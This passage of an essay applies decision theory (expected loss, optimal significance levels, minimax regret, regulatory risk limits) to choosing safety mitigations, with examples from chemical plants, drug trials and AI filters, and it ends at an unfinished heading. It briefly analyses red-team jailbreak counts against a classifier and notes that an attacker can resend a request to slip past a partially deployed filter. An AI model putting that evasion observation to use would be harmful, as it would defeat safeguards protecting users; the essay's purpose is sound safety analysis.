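In a hypothetical example, a chemical company can buy a monitoring system for $2 million a year. Its plant has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would cost $1 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. The system must therefore remove 20% of the risk to break even. Engineers expect it to remove 30%, which would reduce the expected loss by $3 million a year, $1 million more than the system costs.

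Suppose the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −10% to 70%. The one-sided p-value is 0.07, so a company that demands proof will not buy the system, but one that minimises expected loss will, if it takes the estimate and its uncertainty at face value. The company loses $1 million a year if the true reduction is only 10% and gains $3 million if it is 50%. These two cases are equally likely, so their average gain is $1 million, the same as before. There is about a 31% chance that the system doesn't repay its cost, but the larger gains in the other cases outweigh those losses.

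The result depends heavily on the cost of the explosion.

| Cost of an explosion | Expected loss per year | Break-even reduction | Net result of a 30% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 200%, which is impossible | Loses $1.7 million a year |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 20% | Gains $1 million a year |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 2% | Gains $28 million a year |

If an explosion would cost $100 million, the system costs twice the entire expected loss, so no evidence about the system, not even a p-value of one in a million, can justify buying it.

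Despite the 2% in the last row, a large potential loss does not justify almost any safety measure, because a measure can also raise the risk, as intensive blood-sugar treatment seems to have raised the death rate in the ACCORD trial. A larger loss increases the expected harm from such a measure too. Suppose the monitoring system either removes 40% of the risk or, by distracting the operators with false alarms, raises it by 60%. With a 10% chance of distraction, the expected reduction is still 30%. If an explosion would cost $1 billion, the company should buy the system only when the chance of distraction is below 20%. At $10 billion the limit rises to 38%, but it stays below 40% however large the loss, because at 40% the expected reduction is zero. If the chance is 45%, the system adds $0.5 million a year to the expected loss from a $1 billion explosion and $5 million a year to that from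 a $10 billion one.

When the potential loss is enormous, the price of the mitigation hardly matters. The company mostly needs to know whether the mitigation would lower the risk on average, so a plausible way for it to backfire deserves more attention than its price.

### Treatment thresholds and frost warnings

Doctors have a version of this rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set it out in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). If treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does net harm H to one who doesn't, then treating is better on average when the probability of disease exceeds

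H / (B + H).

For a treatment with a benefit ten times its harm, the threshold for treating is a 1/11 probability of disease, or about 9%. A doctor who follows this rule will treat many people who turn out not to have the disease, but will still do better for patients as a whole than one who waits to be sure.

The same formula applies to a mitigation that may not work. Suppose the monitoring system either halves the risk of a $1 billion explosion or does nothing. If it works, it reduces the expected loss by $5 million a year, for a net gain of $3 million after its $2 million cost. If it doesn't, the company loses the $2 million. The company should buy the system if the chance that it works is above 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. For a $10 billion explosion, the net gain from a working system is $48 million, so the threshold falls to 2/(48 + 2), or 4%, and wrongly rejecting the system costs 24 times as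 much as wrongly adopting it.

Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss ratio*. A fruit grower can pay C to heat an orchard overnight, or risk losing a crop worth L to frost. If heating always saves the crop, it pays when the probability of frost is above C/L. For a mitigation that removes only a fraction r of the risk, the threshold becomes C/(r × L). For the monitoring system, with a 30% reduction and a $1 billion loss, the threshold is a yearly risk of 0.67%. The ratio is useful when engineers know how well a safeguard works but are unsure how likely the accident is, because they only have to judge whether the risk is above 0.67%.

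### The classifier counts as a bet

Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's exchange classifier with the last-generation system mainly by vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, because alternatives such as the time to the first discovery depend more on how much red-teaming each system received. The exchange classifier had 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries and the older system had 13 in 695,000, and an exact test gave a p-value of about 0.25. Someone minimising expected loss would instead want the probability that the true rate fell and the expected size of the fall.

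Getting them takes Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each vulnerability rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to obtain a *posterior*. When analysts know little in advance, they often use the Jeffreys prior, which for counts like these has the effect of adding half a vulnerability to each total. The counts become 2.5 and 13.5, and since the exchange classifier received 226 of every 921 queries,

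P(exchange classifier has the lower rate) = P(Beta(2.5, 13.5) < 226/921) ≈ 0.84,

where Beta is a standard distribution for proportions. The expected rates are 2.5/226 = 0.0111 and 13.5/695 = 0.0194 per 1,000 queries, a reduction of 43%. The raw counts give 53%.

These figures depend somewhat on the prior. A flat prior, which adds one vulnerability to each count, gives a probability of 79% and an expected reduction of 34%. The figures also depend on treating queries as independent trials, although the queries are not independent. If the counts carry only half as much information as independent trials would, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 75% and an expected reduction of 34%.

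Whether the upgrade is worth buying depends on the losses it would prevent. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its model, the extra compute would cost roughly $12 million a year. If losses fall in proportion to the vulnerability rate, a 43% reduction covers that cost when the expected loss from jailbreaks that get past the old filter is at least $28 million a year. With a 34% reduction, the threshold is $35 million. The statistical choices therefore change the threshold by about a quarter, while estimates of the expected loss from a weapons-related jailbreak could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

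### A significance level that reflects the costs

An organisation that evaluates many mitigations may still want a fixed cut-off for its tests, and it can choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose each mitigation either does nothing or has one known effect. Let z be the measured effect divided by its standard error, and let θ be the average value of z when the mitigation works. If the organisation adopts a mitigation whenever z exceeds a cut-off k, it adopts a useless one with probability α = 1 − Φ(k) and rejects a useful one with probability β = Φ(k − θ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

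Write A for the cost of a mistaken adoption, R for the cost of a mistaken rejection, and π for the prior probability that the mitigation works. The expected cost is

(1 − π) × A × α + π × R × β.

Raising k shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where a slight change in k alters both by the same amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = θ/2 + ln(ω)/θ, where ω = (1 − π)A / (πR),

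so the best significance level is α = Φ(−θ/2 − ln(ω)/θ). Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, presents this formula and credits Savage and Dennis Lindley with first proposing to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates.

The table applies it to a mitigation that has an even chance of working and, if it works, a true effect of 2.5 standard errors. At the usual 5% level, a test misses 20% of the mitigations that work.

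| Cost of mistaken rejection, relative to mistaken adoption | Best significance level | Useful mitigations missed | Expected cost, relative to using 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.5% | 37% | 75% |
| Equal | 11% | 11% | 86% |
| Ten times | 37% | 1.5% | 26% |
| A hundred times | 72% | 0.1% | 4% |

If a mistaken rejection causes ten times the loss of a mistaken adoption, using a 5% significance level makes the expected loss about four times as large as it needs to be. In this example, the 5% level minimises expected loss only if a mistaken adoption causes 2.7 times the loss of a mistaken rejection.

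The last row is questionable because, at a level of 72%, the organisation would adopt a mitigation even if it had performed slightly worse than nothing in its test. That makes sense only because the model assumes that a mitigation either helps or does nothing. If the mitigation might do harm, a disappointing result is also evidence that it does.

Keeping the significance level fixed changes the relative weight of the two errors whenever the amount of data changes. Pericchi and Pereira (2013), in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, give an example in which researchers plan a test with 20 observations, a 5% false positive rate and a 9% false negative rate. They then find they can get 100 observations for the same price. If they keep the 5% level, the false negative rate drops to about 3 in 10 million, and the false positive rate, which they meant to be about half the false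 negative rate, is now nearly 200,000 times as high. To keep the original weighting, they would have to lower the significance level to 0.033%.

### Thresholds for drugs and heart devices

The FDA normally requires a one-sided significance level of 2.5% in drug trials, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the level that would minimise expected harm to patients. They assumed that a drug was equally likely to improve the measured outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation or to do nothing except cause side effects.

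For the costs, they used figures from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. The harm of approving a useless drug is 0.07 per patient, the average harm from adverse effects of medical treatment on a scale where death counts as 1. The harm of rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

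The two economists also counted the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug and the delay that each extra participant causes for everyone waiting for an effective one. They then looked for the trial size and cut-off that together gave the lowest expected loss.

Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so a mistaken rejection is about ten times as harmful as a mistaken approval. The best significance level was 27.9%, in a trial with 1,027 patients in each group. For cirrhosis of the liver it was 16.6%, and for heart disease caused by high blood pressure 8.1%. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it was 1.2%, which is stricter than the FDA's standard. The published version of the paper (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

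The strict level for the prostate trial comes mainly from the trial's size. With 2,414 patients in each group, it can keep both error rates below 2%. The losses from the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.07 and 0.05, so the strict level doesn't imply that men with a milder cancer need extra protection from useless drugs. With the same losses and a trial as small as the pancreatic one, Grieve's formula gives a level of about 6%, which is laxer than the FDA's.

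The figure for pancreatic cancer assumes even odds that a drug works. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, the best significance level for the same trial would be about 8.5%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also used the same 0.07 for every drug, although many cancer drugs are much more toxic than the average treatment. Assuming lower odds or greater toxicity weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. Even if the best level is 8.5%, the FDA's 2.5% looks too strict for people who will otherwise soon die.

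Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, based their losses on patients' preferences. They used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices that differed in added years of life, physical function, and the risk of complications or death. The choices show how much benefit patients require before they accept a given risk, and the researchers used this to work out how much each kind of error would harm patients.

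For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best significance level was 3.2%, with a power of 83.2%. By Grieve's formula, those error rates correspond to weighting a mistaken approval about three and a half times as heavily as a mistaken rejection. For riskier devices or more cautious patients, the best level could fall below 2.5%. Device manufacturers, who helped pay for the study and employed several of its authors, had an interest in a more lenient standard, but the result gives very little support for one.

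The FDA itself has started to make room for this kind of reasoning. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from January 2026, describes a success criterion of the form

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the probability required. A manufacturer can choose a and c so that the trial keeps the usual 2.5% error rate. It can also use the probability directly. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 98%, the chance that it doesn't is 2%, and the question is whether 2% is low enough in the circumstances.

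The guidance also allows criteria that reflect the consequences of a decision. A manufacturer might set a criterion high enough for the benefit to outweigh the drug's risks, or take account of how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. It might also estimate the losses from approving an ineffective drug and from failing to approve an effective one, and choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss. This doesn't commit the FDA to much, because the document is a non-binding draft that presents minimising expected loss as one possible approach and gives no method for setting the losses.

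A probability requirement can also conflict with Claxton's rule. The chemical company's monitoring system has about a 69% chance of removing at least 20% of the risk, which is what it needs to break even. A company that insisted on 97.5% would reject the system and forgo an expected gain of $1 million a year. For the two rules to agree, the required probability has to be based on the losses. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, makes a similar point about Bayesian rules that designers tune to a conventional error rate. Ji writes that the effect of this tuning is unclear, and cites the biostatistician Frank Harrell's complaint that it confuses two kinds of probability.

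### Invented priors

This approach depends on probabilities that somebody has to supply. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, reports an objection by Deborah Mayo and Richard Morey to basing these probabilities on how often similar hypotheses are true. The analyst has to choose which hypotheses count as similar, and no single choice is right. The monitoring system could be grouped with other alarm systems, safety measures at chemical plants, or products whose makers paid for the trial, and each group may have a different success rate. Mayo and Morey add that even if the group were settled, nobody could know its rate.

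Ji replies that conventional trials rest on prior judgements too. To decide how many patients to recruit, researchers assume an event rate and an effect size, usually from earlier studies or expert opinion. A Bayesian analyst writes such assumptions down as a prior, so critics can dispute them and try others. This is true but answers only part of the objection. An optimistic prior makes a useless drug more likely to pass, whereas a wrong guess about the effect size in a conventional trial wastes money or misses a real effect without raising that risk.

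A better defence is to show when the prior changes the decision. Suppose a sceptic's prior for the monitoring system's effect is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The engineers' estimate of 30% is about equally uncertain, so the sceptic's posterior mean is about halfway between the two, at 15%. For a $1 billion explosion, the break-even effect is 20%, so the sceptic should decline. For a $10 billion explosion, it is 2%, so the sceptic should buy. In the second case, only someone who was almost certain beforehand that the effect was within about 11 percentage points of zero would still decline.

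A prior can also take account of how many proposed mitigations are useless, which was a main reason for demanding proof. Suppose that 10 of the 100 proposed mitigations work, and that each of those would halve the chemical plant's risk at a cost of $2 million a year. Before any test, a mitigation's expected reduction in risk is 5%. After a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the expected reduction is 32% for a mitigation that passes and 1.1% for one that fails. If an explosion would cost $1 billion, the company should deploy only mitigations that pass, judging each on its own. If it would cost $10 billion, the company should deploy even an untested mitigation, but not one that has failed the test. A failed test can therefore change the decision that minimises expected loss, even when the stakes are high.

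### Optimistic sponsors

Anyone with a product to sell has a reason to choose an optimistic prior. In comments on the FDA's draft, the biostatisticians Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming and two colleagues warned that trials would lose their objectivity if they used priors specific to the company sponsoring them. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, agrees that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior. He says the company should state and justify its prior, and show the results without it. A reader of his blog objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they choose their own priors. Gelman answered that they already choose the statistical model and the effect size used to plan the trial.

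The draft guidance has similar protections. Manufacturers should fix and justify the prior before the trial. The FDA also suggests that a sceptical prior might suit a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, though it says this has not been standard practice. These protections work because the FDA has statisticians who can refuse a bad prior, but nobody can do so when a company assesses its own safeguard.

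Such a company may well be tempted to undervalue a safeguard, because it has to pay for it. The easiest way to do this is to assume that an accident is unlikely. If the chemical company puts the yearly risk of an explosion at 0.5% instead of 1%, the break-even effect doubles to 40%, and a system that removes 30% of the risk no longer seems worth $2 million. An outside reviewer should therefore check the estimate of the baseline risk as closely as the claims about the product.

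### Disputed losses

People also disagree about how bad each error would be. Aisbett cites the statistician Sander Greenland's argument that nobody can estimate these losses without knowing the purpose of the analysis, and that people other than the researchers may be better placed to estimate them. She finds that the "optimal" significance level depends heavily on these losses and on how often the tested hypotheses are true, so a level that suits one set of assumptions can lead to large losses under another.

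Her alternative is to test at several significance levels and make a bigger commitment at each stricter one. In her example, a pet-food company studying a diet for overweight dogs might recommend it to local vets if the result is significant at 5%, advertise it more widely at 1%, and manufacture it at 0.1%. This approach never achieves the lowest possible average cost, but it may cost less than using an "optimal" level based on wrong assumptions. A company could introduce a safeguard in similar stages. Staging helps less when the safeguard protects nobody until it is fully deployed, as with a filter that attackers can avoid by using an unguarded version of the same model.

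Those who favour minimising expected loss can reply that a rough estimate of the loss ratio is usually better than none. In the earlier example with an effect of 2.5 standard errors, an organisation that believes mistaken rejection is ten times as bad as mistaken adoption would use the 37% level. If the two are in fact equally bad, using 37% instead of 5% raises its expected loss by 0.07 of the loss from a mistaken adoption. If mistaken rejection really is ten times as bad, using 5% instead of 37% raises its expected loss by 0.75 of the loss from a mistaken adoption. If those are the only two possibilities, the organisation should prefer the 37% level if it sees more than about a 9% chance that the higher ratio is right.

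Keeping the 5% significance level does not settle the dispute, because that level also implies a loss ratio. In this example, the implied ratio puts more weight on mistaken adoption. When the ratio is stated, people who object to it can at least say which figure they would change. But some of them object to putting deaths and compute bills on one scale at all, and changing the figures will not satisfy them.

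For failures that have never happened, the baseline risk may be harder to agree on than the loss. Suppose one expert thinks an AI model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. A $2 million safeguard breaks even under the first estimate if it removes 2% of the risk, but under the second it costs 20 times the entire expected loss. A company that trusts both experts equally will average their estimates. The average is about 0.5%, almost all of it from the first expert's estimate, and the safeguard must then remove 4% of the risk to break even. If the company can't justify equal weights, or any others, it has no single expected loss to minimise.

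## The view that the largest possible regret should be limited

A company that can't decide how much to trust each of its two experts can still calculate what it would lose by following the wrong one. Suppose the $2 million safeguard removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 billion disaster. If the first expert is right that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the second is right that the chance is 1 in 100,000, it prevents an expected loss of only $10,000 a year.

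The econometrician Charles Manski has argued since the early 2000s for making such decisions without a prior. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2022) accepts that averaging over a prior may be appealing, but only when there is a credible basis for the prior. He doesn't want to use a significance test instead, because it caps the chance of one error at 5% regardless of how much harm each error does. In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, Manski (2019) says that decision theory should replace these tests in choosing medical treatments.

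His preferred criterion, which Savage proposed in 1951, is *minimax regret*. *Regret* is the difference between the outcome of the option chosen and that of the best option, had the truth been known. The decision-maker finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest. For the company, in millions of dollars a year:

| Option | Regret if the first expert is right | Regret if the second expert is right | Largest regret |
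|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not deploy | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy to 80% of cases | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the first expert is right, leaving the safeguard out saves $2 million and loses $10 million, so the regret is 8. If the second is right, deploying it wastes $2 million. Now suppose the company deploys to a fraction f of cases, and that costs and benefits are both proportional to f. Its regret is 8(1 − f) if the first expert is right and 2f if the second is. The first falls as f rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

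8(1 − f) = 2f, which gives f = 0.8.

In general, if a working safeguard has a net benefit B and a useless one wastes C, the fraction of cases covered is B / (B + C), which is one minus the treatment threshold that doctors use. If a company knew the chance that the first expert is right, it would deploy everywhere when that chance was above 20% and nowhere when it was below. With no idea of the chance, it covers 80% of cases.

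Limiting regret is different from preparing for the worst. If the first expert is right, the company expects to lose $100 million a year without the safeguard and $92 million with it, including its price. Someone who wants the smallest worst-case loss would therefore deploy everywhere. But suppose both experts agree that the risk is 1 in 100 and disagree about whether the safeguard works. If it doesn't, the company expects to lose $102 million with it and $100 million without it, so the same person would leave it out. The largest regret is the same in both cases, $8 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) point out in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* that minimising the worst-case loss means never approving a new policy that might do harm. Savage called that criterion "ultra-pessimistic" but denied that minimax regret was.

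### Deploying to some cases

Partial deployment is a hedge only if covering 80% of cases gives roughly 80% of the benefit. A pharmacist's second check comes close to this because each check protects one patient, but a filter on an AI model does not. If the filter screens a random 80% of requests, an attacker who sends the same request ten times has an 89% chance that at least one goes unscreened, so the company would pay for most of the safeguard and get very little protection.

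Other mitigations can't be partly deployed. A nuclear plant can't install 80% of a backup pump, although the owner of ten similar plants could install pumps in eight. If the company has to choose between full deployment and none, it should deploy everywhere, because its largest possible regret is then 2 rather than 8. Choosing at random doesn't limit regret the way partial deployment does. With an 80% chance of full deployment, the average regret is 1.6 before the draw, but afterwards the company could face a regret of 2 if it deployed or 8 if it didn't.

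When the cases are people, partial deployment can also be unfair. Patients whose prescriptions go unchecked have the same claim to protection as everyone else, and limiting the hospital's largest possible regret is little comfort to them. Partial deployment is easier to defend if a lottery or rota gives everyone the same chance of being left out. It is harder to defend if the hospital leaves out whichever ward is least likely to complain, or if patients wrongly believe their prescriptions were checked.

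Manski (2023) devotes a lecture in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* to "diversified treatment" and applies the idea to tuberculosis. Splitting patients at random also preserves a comparison group. But Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, finds it hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a whole population to an intervention at random.

### Deciding from an estimate

With test data, the decision-maker chooses a rule for responding to whatever the data turn out to be. The regret of a rule is its average loss over all the results the test might give, compared with always making the right choice. Take an estimate of net benefit that is normally distributed around the truth, and the simple rule of deploying whenever the estimate is positive. If the true net benefit is h standard errors above zero, the estimate will be negative with probability Φ(−h), and the mistake then costs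 h. The regret, in standard errors, is

h × Φ(−h).

The regret is small when h is small, because the mistake matters little, and also when h is large, because the mistake is rare. It peaks at h = 0.75, where the decision-maker makes the wrong choice 23% of the time and the regret is 0.17 standard errors. For harmful mitigations, the calculation is the same with the sign reversed. No other rule has a lower maximum regret.

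A one-sided 5% test against break-even supports deploying a mitigation only if its estimated net benefit is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true net benefit is h standard errors, the expected regret from mistakenly rejecting the mitigation is h × Φ(1.645 − h) standard errors. This peaks at about 0.84, roughly five times the maximum under a rule of deploying whenever the estimate is above zero.

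In the trial of the pharmacist's check, the standard error of the net benefit was about $1,840 per 1,000 prescriptions. Deploying on any positive estimate therefore has a largest regret of about $310 per 1,000 prescriptions, compared with $1,540 for the test. The estimated net benefit was $2,000, so the hospital group should start checking, although the test would have required an estimate of about $3,030. Claxton's reasoning led to the same decision, but limiting the largest regret doesn't require a prior.

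In some problems, even unlimited data would leave the size of the effect uncertain, for instance when the people studied differ from those the policy will affect. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) studies such problems and also finds the minimax-regret rule less conservative than tests at the 1% and 5% levels.

The positive-estimate rule is all or nothing, so a slightly different result from the same trial could reverse the decision. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes minimising average squared regret, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Under that criterion, partial deployment is optimal even after the trial, and the fraction deployed can serve as a measure of how strongly the evidence favours the treatment. For a normal estimate z standard errors above zero, the fraction is about 1/(1 + e^(−2.46z)). By this formula, the hospital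 group would check about 94% of its prescriptions.

### The weight implied by a 5% test

A decision-maker may mind one kind of regret more than the other. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, distinguishes between the regret from choosing an inferior new treatment and the regret from rejecting a superior one. The decision-maker multiplies the first by a weight K and then minimizes the larger of the two. A higher cut-off reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the best cut-off makes the two equal after weighting. Any cut-off therefore implies a value of K.

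| Deploy if the estimate exceeds | One-sided significance level | Largest regret, mistaken adoption | Largest regret, mistaken rejection | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 standard errors | 80% | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1.645 standard errors | 5% | 0.0082 | 0.837 | 102 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 2.5% | 0.0037 | 1.03 | 280 |

Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, attribute the 5% test's weight of 102.4 to the 2012 paper. Under this view, a company would use that test only if it weighed a dollar wasted on a mitigation that doesn't repay its cost as heavily as $102 lost by leaving out one that does. At the FDA's usual 2.5% level, the weight is about 280.

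Such an extreme number reflects an asymmetry in the test itself and doesn't depend on looking only at worst cases. The worst mistaken rejection is of a mitigation with a net benefit of 1.45 standard errors, which the test misses 58% of the time. The worst mistaken adoption is of one with a net harm of 0.43 standard errors, which passes only 1.9% of the time. Someone who instead averages over all possible effects with a flat prior would still need a weight of about 80 to justify the 5% cut-off.

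The usual defence of a high K is that people particularly dislike making things worse. This makes some sense for a new drug, which could injure patients who would have been fine without it. For a safety mitigation, the status quo already includes the severe failure. Most people would rather waste some money than leave out a measure that would have prevented that failure, so their asymmetry is the opposite of the test's.

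Accounting for the high cost of a missed failure doesn't require a K below 1. The estimate of net benefit already includes that cost, so even with equal weights, a more costly failure makes deployment more likely. Someone who also gives mistaken rejection ten times the weight of mistaken deployment would deploy a mitigation even when the estimate was as much as 0.85 standard errors below break-even. This additional precaution needs a separate justification.

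### When a significance test has a basis

Armstrong and colleagues argue that hypothesis tests have a basis in decision theory, in response to the complaint that much of what empirical economists do has none. Suppose each type of error causes a fixed loss, whatever the size of the effect, and missing an effect smaller than the minimum the study was designed to detect causes no loss. A test with a 5% significance level and 80% power then minimises the largest expected loss if a false positive causes four times the loss of a false negative, because 4 × 5% equals the 20% chance of missing an effect of that minimum size.

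The difference between 4 and 102 comes from assuming fixed costs, which is a poor assumption for safety mitigations. Rejecting a guard rail that would have saved ten lives is worse than rejecting one that would have saved two, and a guard rail that saves slightly less than the planned minimum is still worth something. Armstrong and colleagues take no strong position on whether the basis they describe is satisfactory.

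They also revive an argument Savage made about groups. People with different priors can agree on a rule in advance if it limits the largest loss that any of them expects. The company's two experts are such a group. The first expects a regret of $8 million a year if the company does nothing, and the second expects $2 million if it deploys everywhere. With 80% deployment, each expects $1.6 million. Savage didn't think that every group would or should accept such a compromise, but thought one might if the remaining loss was small enough that nobody considered the proposal a serious mistake. The members also have to commit before they see the data, because afterwards some will want to back out.

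The best argument for a strict test concerns incentives. In later work that the review describes, Tetenov considered a regulator facing companies that know more than it does about their own products. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million to the manufacturer. If the regulator tests at the 5% level, the maker of a useless product can expect to earn 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, which only covers the trial. If the regulator approves every product with a positive estimate, the same company can expect to earn $100 million, so companies will soon submit many useless products for testing.

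This supports a strict test when the seller of a safeguard runs the trial, but not when a company is deciding whether to buy one for its own use. That company gains nothing from a misleading result, unless a favourable one would let it release a profitable model that it would otherwise have to hold back.

### Objections to minimax regret

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose the company can't deploy partially, so it chooses full deployment, with a largest regret of 2. Somebody then mentions that it could also scrap an older safeguard. That would save $7 million a year, but if the first expert is right, it would add $20 million to the expected loss. If the second expert is right, scrapping the old safeguard is now the best option, and the regrets of the other options rise by 7. The largest regret is now 9 for deploying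 the new safeguard, 8 for leaving things as they are, and 21 for scrapping the old one. The company should therefore leave things as they are, although it would have deployed the new safeguard if nobody had mentioned scrapping the old one.

Manski lists this objection himself in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. He generally holds that when no rule is better in every state, there are reasonable ways to choose among rules but no optimal way. He also suggests that a simple rule with a small maximum regret may be attractive even if that regret isn't the smallest possible. On that approach, the company would ask whether it could accept a regret of $2 million a year, and wouldn't treat the gap between 8 and 9 as decisive.

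The result depends just as much on which states are listed as possible. Suppose someone adds a state in which the safeguard makes staff complacent and raises the expected loss by $30 million a year. The regret from deploying everywhere is then $32 million in that state, and the best fraction falls from 80% to 8/(8 + 32), or 20%, however improbable the state is.

A very long list can even make the evidence irrelevant. Opocher describes a result by the econometrician Jörg Stoye for cases that differ in a continuous characteristic, such as a plant's exact age. If the effect at one age may be completely unrelated to the effect at any other, no finite trial provides information about the next plant. The minimax-regret rule is then to ignore the data and deploy with a probability of one half. Stoye later showed that pooling results from different cases can be optimal again if the characteristic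 can change the effect only by a limited amount.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, accepts that the list of possible states is subjective, since it contains whatever the decision-maker believes could occur, though evidence can shorten it. People who use priors have to make a list too, but they can give a far-fetched state a tiny probability. Someone using minimax regret must either count that state in full or leave it out.

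The criterion also ignores probabilities that people know. If similar safeguards have worked 5% of the time and that record is a good guide, leaving the safeguard out has an average regret of 5% of $8 million, or $0.4 million. Deploying to 80% of cases still has an average regret of $1.6 million, so ignoring the record costs $1.2 million a year. Manski replies that minimax regret is meant for people without such knowledge, and that those with partial knowledge can use a hybrid, minimising the largest average regret over the probabilities they consider credible. If the company believes the chance is between 5% and 15%, it should not deploy under the hybrid, because the whole range is below the 20% threshold. If the range is 10% to 30%, the hybrid again recommends deploying to 80% of cases. This reply largely meets the objection, although someone still has to justify the ends of the range.

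With a good estimate, the possibility of a severe failure doesn't dominate the decision, even if the failure's cost has no clear upper limit. In the hospital's case, the largest regret occurs at a true net benefit of about $1,400 per 1,000 prescriptions, so it doesn't matter whether the largest conceivable benefit is a million dollars or a billion. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove a similar result for decision-makers who can also pay for a second study.

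That defence depends on having an estimate whose error doesn't grow with the size of the possible disaster. Without one, the company has to use a table like the one for the two experts. If the safeguard might prevent an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the company should deploy it to 99.8% of cases. If it might also cause a loss of the same size, the fraction drops to about half. The exact fraction depends on the ratio of the two worst-case losses, which somebody has had to imagine.

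## The view that safety should outweigh cost by more than its expected value

Minimax regret, in its usual form, treats a dollar wasted on a useless safeguard the same as a dollar lost by leaving out a good one, but many safety laws do not. Some set a maximum level of risk, whatever it costs to meet. Others consider cost but give safety more weight, or call for precautions before anyone has proved the danger. Defenders of these rules think expected loss omits facts that matter, such as that a chemical plant's neighbours never agreed to the risk of an explosion.

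### Limits that cost cannot override

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published limits of this kind in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable, and an operator must reduce the risk below the limit or stop the activity.

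Suppose the chemical company's plant has a 1% chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would have a 5% chance of killing a particular neighbour. The neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The $2 million monitoring system removes about 30% of the risk, lowering it only to about 1 in 2,900. If the company goes by expected loss, it should buy the system and keep operating, but to meet the limit it must either find measures that together remove 80% of the risk or close the plant.

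*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and West, describes an earlier proposal by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr suggested the same ceiling for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000, because people accept risks of that size in everyday life. He held that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should choose how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now choose their own risk tolerances, even for military uses. They want military AI to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical systems.

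Limiting each person's risk does not limit how many people a single accident can kill, because a neighbour's risk is the same whether 100 or 100,000 people live near the plant. HSE therefore also says that the yearly probability of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000.

In aircraft design, the worse a failure's consequences, the lower its permitted probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance sets a target of less than 1 in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft. The figure is based on accident records, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and roughly a tenth of these were caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators divided the resulting rate of 1 in 10 million among an assumed 100 possible failures. An aircraft maker can't win approval by arguing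 that a backup system would cost more than the value of the lives it would save. Even so, if all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have about five catastrophes a year.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the aviation target only as an analogy. Navaie proposes no numerical target for AI because AI has no comparable accident record, its ways of failing are poorly defined, and the systems keep changing. Instead, Navaie asks for stricter evidence for a safety claim when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. Current research seems far from this standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, none cited an independent check of its central claim.

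Navaie's principle suits a company that would not release a dangerous model without a filter. If the model is already in service, the principle would delay the filter longest where the failure is worst.

### Fixed budgets for severe AI failures

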